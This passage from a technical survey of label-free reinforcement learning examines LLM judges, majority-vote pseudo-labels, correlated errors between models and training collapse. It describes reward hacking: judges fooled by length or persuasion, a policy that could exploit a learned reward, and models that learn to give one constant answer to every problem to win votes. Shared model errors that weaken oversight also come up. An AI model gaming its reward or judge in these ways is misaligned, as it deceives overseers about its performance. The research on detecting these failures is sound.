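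In one of their examples, two messages try to comfort a friend who has lost a job, and the person objects that one of them dismisses the friend's feelings. A model might prefer the other message only because it is better organised. The reward would be right for this pair, but the same judge would also reward a policy that learned to write well-organised messages that dismiss people's feelings.

The same mismatch was rare when models solved mathematics problems. Such problems have many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time. This result applies to solving mathematics, but a verifier that judges a proof by choosing among three scores can also guess. That weakness led to the meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

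The percentages depend on what counts as flawed, and a model that noticed a real problem the person hadn't mentioned could be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues checked their measure on 49 hand-labelled criticisms, and the version they adopted for training was right on 86% of them. Models were much worse at judging whether a criticism was sound when they had no human criticisms for comparison, with Gemini 2.5 Pro right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%.

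A second check of the criticism is unlikely to work as well on subjective tasks as it does on proofs. An objection to a proof usually points to a particular line that either follows or doesn't, while an objection to an essay can be true but unimportant. Wang and colleagues use human criticisms to train a model that predicts which criticisms are sound, so their method still uses human labels.

### Self-preference and persuasion

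Models tend to overrate their own work. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does little harm, because GRPO subtracts the group average. Inflated scores become a problem when so many answers get the top score that the judge can't separate them, or when some wrong answers' scores are inflated more than those of right ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning. In a group of rollouts, this bias would probably favour the most typical mistakes, much as a majority vote does.

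The obvious remedy is a judge from another model family. The same study found larger gains from this than from self-verification or a judge in the same family, and the difference grew with model size and with training for reasoning. It advises against using strong reasoning models as their own verifiers. But a comparably able model from another family isn't always available, and using one means the model no longer improves through its own criticism. The self-assessment reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is a compromise, because it trains the generator to match a separate verifier whose training began with expert labels.

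Answers can also get a high score from a judge without being better. Longer answers are the best-known example, and the answers in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* grew longer in every round. Zhu and colleagues showed that changing only the training prompts could raise a model's scores for its own answers without any improvement according to the outside judge. Training on such prompts made the answers much worse. A variant that gives more weight to rankings that stay the same between rounds also failed, perhaps because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

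Many judging prompts try to prevent this with instructions. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers, and *MetaRubric* warns against rewarding "unsupported certainty". Kimi K2's rubrics forbid answers from justifying themselves, which removes one means of persuasion. The wording of a prompt can matter. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one five-point judging prompt with another, agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. But an instruction only helps against the kinds of persuasion its author thought of, and the model may learn others during reinforcement learning.

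## Judging when agreement is evidence of correctness

Votes over answers, repeated checks of a step and comparisons between completers all assume that several fallible opinions can be more reliable than one. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which depends on two conditions that language models can fail to meet.

### The jury theorem

Suppose that n voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with probability p, and that the votes are independent. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

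$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one vote is right | 5 votes | 17 votes | 65 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 80% | 95% |
| 52% | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| 40% | 32% | 20% | 5% |

As the number of independent votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each vote is right more than half the time, and zero if each is right less than half the time. When each vote's accuracy is near one half, the majority's accuracy changes slowly as votes are added. With 65 votes that are each right 52% of the time, the majority is still wrong more than a third of the time.

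Independence is the easier condition to meet for samples from a single model, because the rollouts for a given problem are drawn independently. The condition on p is harder to meet because p varies from problem to problem. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. With two possible answers, a majority vote among 65 samples gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. The vote is therefore right about 50% of the time, ten points less than a single sample, even though the average p is above one half.

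### More than two answers

Most mathematics problems have many possible answers, so the correct one can win a vote with less than half of the samples if it is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, each gets 5%, and a vote among 64 samples almost always picks the correct one. If a single wrong answer gets 35%, the correct answer wins only about 28% of the time with 64 samples and about 2% of the time with 1,024.

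How useful a vote is depends on why the model makes mistakes. Arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, but misreading the question or forgetting a case probably leads many attempts to the same wrong answer.

Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on multiple-choice questions, because there are few wrong answers to choose from and the layout can influence which one a model picks, so part of the agreement is on a letter rather than on the content of an answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reordered the options of 48 graduate-level science questions twice and took 50 samples each time. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1.

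### Errors that more samples remove

A vote can fail because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour an answer that isn't the most probable one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates these two errors for problems with two possible answers. Call the answer that a model would give most often over unlimited samples the population majority. Let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a vote among m samples differs from it. The chance that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

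$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2mg^2}$$

Here g is the distance between one half and the model's chance of answering correctly. The bound on V is an instance of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average differs from its expected value.

The bound is loose. With g = 0.1 and m = 65, it allows a sampling error of 27%, while the true figure is 5%. It still shows that the number of samples needed for a given guarantee scales with 1/g², so a problem the model gets right 55% of the time needs about four times as many samples as one it gets right 60% of the time.

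When B is 1, the formula becomes U = 1 − V. Only sampling error can then produce a right label, and taking more samples removes that error. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 70 problems and 40% of the time on 30 others. Labels from a single sample are right 54% of the time overall. A vote among 65 samples raises this to 68%, and unlimited samples raise it to 70%. Over the same steps, accuracy on the 30 harder problems falls from 40% to 5% and then to zero.

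Since more samples can't fix most of the remaining error, it often makes sense to stop sampling early. Ding simulated a rule that stops once a consensus has formed. The rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Why agreement can't expose a wrong population majority

If a model answers 12 in 60% of its samples and 15 in the other 40%, a majority vote picks 12 whether the correct answer is 12 or 15. Any procedure that uses only these samples must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A large majority is evidence that another vote would have the same winner, but it is evidence that the winner is correct only if we already know something about how often this model's large majorities are right on this kind of problem.

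That knowledge can come from labelled problems or, to a limited extent, from logic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests pairs of models on complementary claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if we don't know which claim is false. If both models accept both claims, they share an error.

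In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true claim, so an observer without labels can be certain that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer to that observer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no label-free method can raise this lower bound without further assumptions about which claims are true.

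The tests covered 15 open models and several datasets. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The check for contradictions could certify only 2% to 11%. It also works worst on the most consistent models, because it can't find anything when a model never contradicts itself.

A similar check for step labels would be to ask a verifier, in separate prompts, whether a step is correct and whether it contains an error, and count how often both answers are yes. Frequent contradictions would be a good reason to distrust the labels, though a low count would be only weak reassurance.

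### How much correlated votes are worth

When votes come from different models, or when we look across many problems at once, the errors are usually correlated. If each of n votes has the same variance and every pair has correlation r, their average varies as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent votes. Sixteen votes with a correlation of 0.2 count as four. However many votes we add, the total never exceeds 1/r, which is five in this case.

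The same formula applies to samples from one model. The samples are independent on each problem, but their errors are correlated across a set of problems because some problems are harder for the model than others. In the earlier example, where the model was right on 90% of attempts at half the problems and 30% at the rest, the correlation between two samples' errors is 0.375, so the 65 samples count as 2.6 independent votes. This count measures redundancy, not accuracy. Adding independent votes that were each right 60% of the time could only have improved accuracy, but the vote in that example was less accurate than a single sample.

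*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. On 1,000 items from MNLI, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

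Each item had 100 human labels, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors are really disputed judgments. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel counted as only 2.7 votes.

Pairwise correlation can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair has a correlation of exactly zero. All three rows below fit this description:

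| Pattern of errors | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Always an even number wrong | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Always an odd number wrong | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

In the second row a unanimous answer is always right, and in the third it is always wrong, though n_eff is 3 throughout. Real models won't behave so neatly, but the example shows that pairwise figures don't determine how reliable a unanimous answer is.

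*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction. The all-wrong rate also limits the accuracy of voting, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, because no such rule can be right when every model is wrong.

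### Measured overlap between models' errors

Several groups have measured how much different models' errors have in common. The last column of the table comes from the formula for n_eff.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate rough quantities. The raw correlation was 0.83, but a few questions with extreme answers inflated it, so the table uses the paper's more robust estimates.

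| Source | Task | Models | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen | Mixed benchmarks | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough estimates | 15 | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

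The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first two concern whether answers are right or wrong and the last two concern the size and direction of numerical errors. Still, none of these groups provides much more evidence than two independent voters would.

Models that give the same wrong answer harm a vote more than models that are wrong on the same question but give different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using the responses of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first dataset and 42% in the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

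Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Ding used a stricter baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each wrong letter overall. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on the same 15 of 46 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as often as this baseline predicts. The sample is tiny, but a shared preference for certain letters does not fully explain the excess.

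### Do stronger models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. This held after controlling for shared developers and, where data were available, shared architectures and similar sizes. In the four-option dataset, accuracy mattered more than origin. When both models were wrong, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 percentage points more often, while having the same developer added 2 points. In the other dataset, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

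Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, computed from the probabilities they assign to each option, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, c_exp is about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. Goel and colleagues found that κ rises as models become more capable.

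Faulty answer keys could account for part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error, and these cases make up a larger fraction of the remaining "errors" as models improve. To account for the link with capability, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) controls for both the average accuracy of a pair and the accuracy gap between its members before testing other causes of shared errors.

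Agreement between models can become more reliable even as their errors become more similar, provided they make fewer errors. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 40% of the time, both wrong 20% of the time, and give the same wrong answer in 45% of those cases. Their agreed answers are right 82% of the time. Now take two strong models that are each wrong 10% of the time, both wrong 5% of the time, and give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases. Their errors are far more alike, yet their agreed answers are right 96% of the time. Agreement becomes less reliable on harder problems, where the strong models' error rate rises to 40% and their errors may still be alike. Label-free training is mainly of interest for these harder problems.

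Shared errors also distort how models judge other models' work. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model as a judge and found that it overrated weaker models, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. A larger verifier that grades a smaller model's solutions has the same problem.

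### Whether a different developer helps

There is only weak evidence that choosing models from different developers makes their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, pairs of judges from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9.

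Gorbett and colleagues explain why a modest drop in correlation achieves so little. If two labellers have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on a share

$$e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

of the items. Two labellers with error rates of 10% would both be wrong on 1% of items if their errors were independent, and on 3.7% if r is 0.3. With right-or-wrong labels, the accuracy of the agreed labels drops from 98.8% to 95.8%. Reducing r to 0.2 lowers the shared errors to 2.8%. Keeping r at 0.3 and halving both error rates lowers them to 1.7%, so better labellers help more than slightly less similar ones.

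Their measurements fit this. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

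When judging whether agreement is evidence of correctness, how labellers fail may matter more than who developed them. For instance, step labels from a small and a large Qwen completer had nearly unrelated errors, even though both models came from the same developer. This may not hold for votes on answers.

### Accuracy by size of majority

Large majorities are right more often than small ones. Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, drew 64 samples per problem from two base models on a set of competition mathematics problems. For both models, the majority answer's accuracy rose with its number of votes and fell sharply when the majority was small. On many problems where the majority answer was wrong, at least one of the 64 samples was correct.

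How far to trust a large majority depends heavily on the model and the task. Ding collected 50 samples per question from students' runs of GPT-4.1 models, and counted how often an answer with at least 80% of the votes was wrong. The figures are for GPQA-Diamond, and each pair of rows uses the same questions:

| Model and prompt | Share of questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
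|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than the smaller model did but was no more accurate, so its agreement was weaker evidence of correctness. Ding suggests that training on human preferences makes a model's answers more alike without making them more correct, but didn't test this.

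The second row is the most relevant to training on reasoning, and it shows that answers backed by a large majority were still wrong more than a quarter of the time. These are 2025 models, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. Among newer models that reason before answering, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.7, on 48 questions with ten samples each.

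### Accuracy by difficulty

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that false majorities become sharply more common as benchmarks get harder. In the TTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority votes were wrong on about a third of MATH-500 problems and nearly two thirds of AIME 2024 problems.

Liao and colleagues also gave extra votes to rollouts whose calculations passed a check by a program. This changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and only 5.4% of AIME problems. The winning answer was wrong most often on AIME, so perhaps the correct answer there had too few votes for the extra weight to matter, or none at all.

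A given vote share is also weaker evidence of correctness on harder problems. Suppose a model reaches 80% agreement on 60% of the problems where its population majority is right and on 20% of those where it is wrong. On an easy set, where the population majority is right on 90% of problems, an answer with 80% agreement is right 96% of the time. On a hard set, where the population majority is right on 30%, an answer with the same agreement is right only 56% of the time. A threshold chosen on easy problems can therefore let through many wrong labels on hard ones.

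### An audit

Since agreement can't establish its own reliability, someone has to compare a sample of agreed labels with the truth. For a dataset of problems or reasoning steps, this could go as follows:

1. Draw items at random from everything the labellers processed, including items that the filter discarded.
2. Have people label these items without seeing the models' labels or votes. Have a second person label some of them, to find out how reliable the human labels are.
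3. Group the items by vote share and by difficulty, and work out the accuracy in each group. Measure difficulty by something other than the vote, such as the level of the exam a problem comes from.
4. Work out the coverage in each difficulty group, meaning the share of items that keep a label.
5. For every pair of labellers, count how often both are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer. Compare the first count with the product of their error rates.
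6. Repeat the vote on the wrongly labelled items with several times as many samples. Errors that disappear came from sampling, and errors that remain come from a wrong population majority.

The sixth step is to decide whether to use a larger vote or a different source of evidence for the labels. A larger vote will help if most errors disappear. If they remain, it will only make the wrong labels more stable, and the labels need the different source.

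The necessary sample size follows from the usual formula for a proportion. To know an accuracy q to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, one needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \; q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

independent items. For an accuracy of 94% and a margin of 2 points, this is about 540. If the filter keeps 70% of items, the audit has to start with about 770 to end up with 540 that kept their labels. An accuracy near 80% needs about 1,540 items for the same margin, and a group of 100 such items gives a margin of 8 points, so it's better to use three or four broad groups than a dozen narrow ones.

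Shared errors are rarer, and their rate is harder to estimate. If two labellers are both wrong on 22 of 540 items, the true rate could be from about 2.5% to 6%. For such small counts Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact intervals and works even when the count is zero. If there are no errors among 50 items, an error rate of 6% is still quite possible.

Steps from the same solution share a problem, an approach and often a mistake that carries forward, so they are not independent. The formula for effective votes applies to them too, with n as the number of steps per solution. If a solution has 11 steps whose labelling errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 2.75 independent steps. Matching 540 independent steps then takes about 2,160 steps from nearly 200 solutions.

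*Athena* reports 94.1% accuracy for the labels on which its completers agreed. Fifty solutions of average length would leave about 385 steps after filtering, which suggests a margin of error of 2.4 points if label errors are independent. If errors within the same solution have a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about 4 points.

Labeling whole solutions may still take less work than labeling one step from each, because a person has to read the earlier steps anyway. But the calculation has to account for steps being grouped by solution and problem. A simple way is to resample whole problems many times, with all their solutions and steps, and see how much the accuracy varies. Ding did something similar, resampling first the students who ran the models and then the questions within each student's runs.

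The way models are run can link their errors even across different problems. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently, but did find one when all questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An audit should therefore use a new seed for each question and, if the prompt contains worked examples, vary them or at least cover several runs.

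A vote-share threshold chosen using the audited items will look more accurate on them than it really is, so part of the sample should be held out to test it. An audit from another domain is a poor substitute for one from the domain where the threshold will be used. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one false and one true claim, it rated the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets.

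The audit can't include the hardest problems, because nobody can label them. The best substitute is a set of problems that are about as hard for the model but whose answers are known and withheld from it. If accuracy at a given vote share falls steadily from the easy groups to the hard ones, it would be unwise to assume that it stops falling on problems nobody can label. The results also apply only to the model that was audited, and reinforcement learning changes that model with every update.

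## What happens to the reward as training goes on

A reward based on a model's own votes nearly always rises during training, because the rollouts only have to agree more often. Accuracy usually rises with it for a while and then falls. He et al. attribute this to sharpening, in which a vote strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. Wilson et al. find that the errors from wrong labels mostly cancel out. The two accounts lead to different expectations about when training fails.

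### How a vote sharpens the model's answers

Take one problem, and let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer. Such rollouts earn a reward r of 1, and all others earn 0. Training often includes a penalty, with weight b, for moving away from a reference model, which at first is the starting model. For a fixed reward, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form: multiply the probability of each rollout by $e^{r/b}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rollouts with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/b}$ and the others a factor of 1, so the majority's new probability is

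$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

With b = 1, the probability of a majority answer rises from 0.40 to 0.64. If the updated policy becomes the reference for a second round and the same answer wins the vote, its probability rises to 0.83, and another such round raises it to 0.93. The formula gives the same increases whether or not the answer is correct.

According to a theorem by He and colleagues, p converges to 1, with its distance from 1 shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/b}$ each round. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. In the limit, the model gives only that answer. The model may still reach the answer by different lines of reasoning, because the rollouts that give it keep their relative probabilities.

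The theorem resets the reference model after every round. If the penalty always referred to the starting model, p would stop at 0.64 in the example. The reset matters little in practice because b is usually tiny. With b = 0.005, the formula raises an answer's probability from 1% to almost 100% in one round. The real speed depends on how far each update moves the model. The two assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 1 on their own, since a probability that rose from 0.4 towards 0.5 in ever smaller steps would satisfy both.

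He et al. checked the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. But a vote among 1,024 rollouts is more stable than a vote among eight, the number used in the main experiments. With eight rollouts, an answer with a probability of 13% appears at most once in about 72% of votes, so a different answer can easily win.

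### The rise and fall of five rewards

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. Early in training, majority-vote rewards worked as well as or better than rewards based on reference answers, as measured on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match the ones a reference answer would give, also fell.

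He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the weight of the penalty and the number of rollouts. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the settings that had made training most stable, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. They also tested four rewards that measure the model's confidence and involve no voting.

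| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
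| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short responses |

The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the token probabilities together, so every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 90%, the product is 35% for ten tokens and 0.003% for a hundred. Majority voting and self-certainty were the most stable, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

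He and colleagues suggest that the decline is a fundamental limit rather than a matter of tuning. One model with 1.7 billion parameters is a narrow basis for that conclusion, although a larger model shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with a majority-vote reward for ten passes through 7,500 problems. Its validation accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%.

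He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. These runs used the trajectory-level entropy reward, so they are only indirect evidence about votes. On 22 of the problems, training just made the model more confident in its first answer, right or wrong. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, apparently depending on how often the highest-reward rollout was correct.

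Training on one problem also changed the answers to others. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each one alone. Every run still corrected the answers to two other problems. Those two were the ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. But a theorem about one problem at a time can't explain these changes.

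### Why many wrong labels cancel out

A problem's gradient is the direction in which its rewards push the model's parameters, and an update adds up the gradients of all the problems in the batch. Wilson and colleagues moved Qwen3-1.7B-Base in small steps along the gradients of different problems. A step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient did.

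In a batch of 64, each of the other 63 problems therefore affects the model's output on a given problem more than half as much as that problem itself does. This is why a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. In a batch of eight, its share is between 3% and 30%, depending on the model.

These percentages understate a problem's own influence. The measure of change grows with the square of the step, so a share of 1% corresponds to about a tenth of the distance moved. Even so, a wrong label has little effect on what the model learns about that label's own problem, and it matters more whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

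Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into a part that points along the reference-based update and a part E at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{ref}} + E, \qquad m = \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The shrinkage, s, acts roughly like a lower learning rate, while the misdirection, m, changes what the model learns. After 20 steps of vote-based training with Qwen3-4B-Base, s was 0.02 and m was 0.24. The vote-based update thus kept 98% of the reference-based step but pointed 14 degrees away from it.

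Someone who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up only about 10 steps from the start. In the same way, unrelated errors from n problems add up to a length that grows as √n. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so in large batches their sum grows almost in proportion to n. If all the gradients and errors have the same length, and a share w of the B problems in a batch has a wrong label, the misdirection is

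$$m = \sqrt{\,w\;\frac{1+(wB-1)\,c_{\text{err}}}{1+(B-1)\,c_{\text{ref}}}\,}$$

$c_{\text{ref}}$ is the average cosine between the reference-based gradients of two problems, and $c_{\text{err}}$ is the same average for the errors. A cosine of 0 means unrelated directions, and 1 means the same direction. The table uses w = 30% and $c_{\text{ref}}$ = 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | Misdirection with unrelated errors (cosine 0) | Misdirection with shared errors (cosine 0.04) |
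|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

Larger batches shrink unrelated errors towards zero no matter how many labels are wrong, but they hardly reduce shared errors. For Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training, the reference-based gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct. The majority-vote errors had an average cosine of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

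Wilson and colleagues also compared the average directions of the two updates for five Qwen and Llama models. After correcting for the limited number of problems, they estimated cosines between 0.997 and 1.013. A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the excess is estimation error.

The comparison leaves out problems on which every rollout should get the same reward, because rewards based on a reference answer produce no update there. Voting still produces updates on many of these problems, including ones the model never solves. Adding them back for Qwen3-4B-Base raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 but hardly changed the estimated average direction. Single updates in real training are therefore noisier than the near-perfect cosines suggest.

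Wilson and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the reference-based rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. They chose which rewards to flip either at random or by taking the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the correct one.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
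|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If rewards are flipped at random at a rate w, a reward of r becomes (1 − 2w)r + w on average. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant w. At a flip rate of 30%, the average update keeps its direction but is only 40% as large. With the length rule, the same number of errors turns the update slightly away from correct answers.

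A learned reward model can have preferences that apply to every problem, and the one in this test had a cosine of 0.982. That is still high, but it describes a policy that hasn't yet had a chance to exploit the reward, so it doesn't rule out exploits later in training, such as appending an easier problem.

Wilson and colleagues stress that similar updates can still lead to different results. After 20 steps, training on reference answers had raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes had raised it only to 77.2%. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but more slowly than the useful signal.

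The evidence has other limits, which they acknowledge. They trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs per reward, and Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. They measured raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales before each update. The runs were also short. The main ones lasted 26 steps, or about 6,700 problems, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about ten times as many.

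Storing labels before training also had a disadvantage. At step 20, the stored labels, which were the starting model's majority answers, were nearly as accurate as the current model's majority answers (right on 33% of problems, compared with 35%). But the stored labels produced only 63% of the reference-based step, while the current model's answers produced 98%. Stored labels may therefore slow learning even when they prevent collapse.

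### One answer for every problem

Errors stop cancelling when many problems share the same error. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Ye and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority vote on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. By the end, the model answered 1 in nearly every rollout for every problem. The average reward, which includes a point for a readable answer, rose from 1.35 to almost the maximum of 2. Accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

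In one example, the task was to find the sum of the positions of a function's two vertical asymptotes. The vote-trained model correctly solved 3x² + 5x + 2 = 0 to get −2/3 and −1, then added them to get −5/3. But it gave 1 as its final answer.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same pattern with the answer 0. After 846 steps of vote-based training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but answered 0. It also derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because every other rollout for the same problem also gave the answer 0.

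Ye and colleagues attribute this to all problems sharing the same parameters. Reinforcing the answer 1 on one problem makes it more likely on the others, where it then gets more votes and is reinforced again. The penalty for diverging from the reference model does little to stop this, because it adds up over tokens, and changing a few answer tokens adds much less to it than changing a whole derivation. Once all the rollouts agree, GRPO's advantages are zero, so the vote provides no gradient to reverse the change.

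The errors would now be coherent, because every wrong label would push towards the same token. The two accounts may therefore describe successive stages of training, with errors cancelling at first and sharpening doing damage once one answer has spread across problems. This is only an inference, because Wilson and colleagues found no shared direction up to step 20, and the studies of collapse didn't measure the alignment of errors.

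Rewarding the reasoning instead of the answer doesn't necessarily prevent collapse. Ye and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from three process reward models (PRMs), without reference answers. With all three, validation accuracy started at about 53% and fell to 2.2% or less within about 40 training steps.

### Why small sets of problems can be safe

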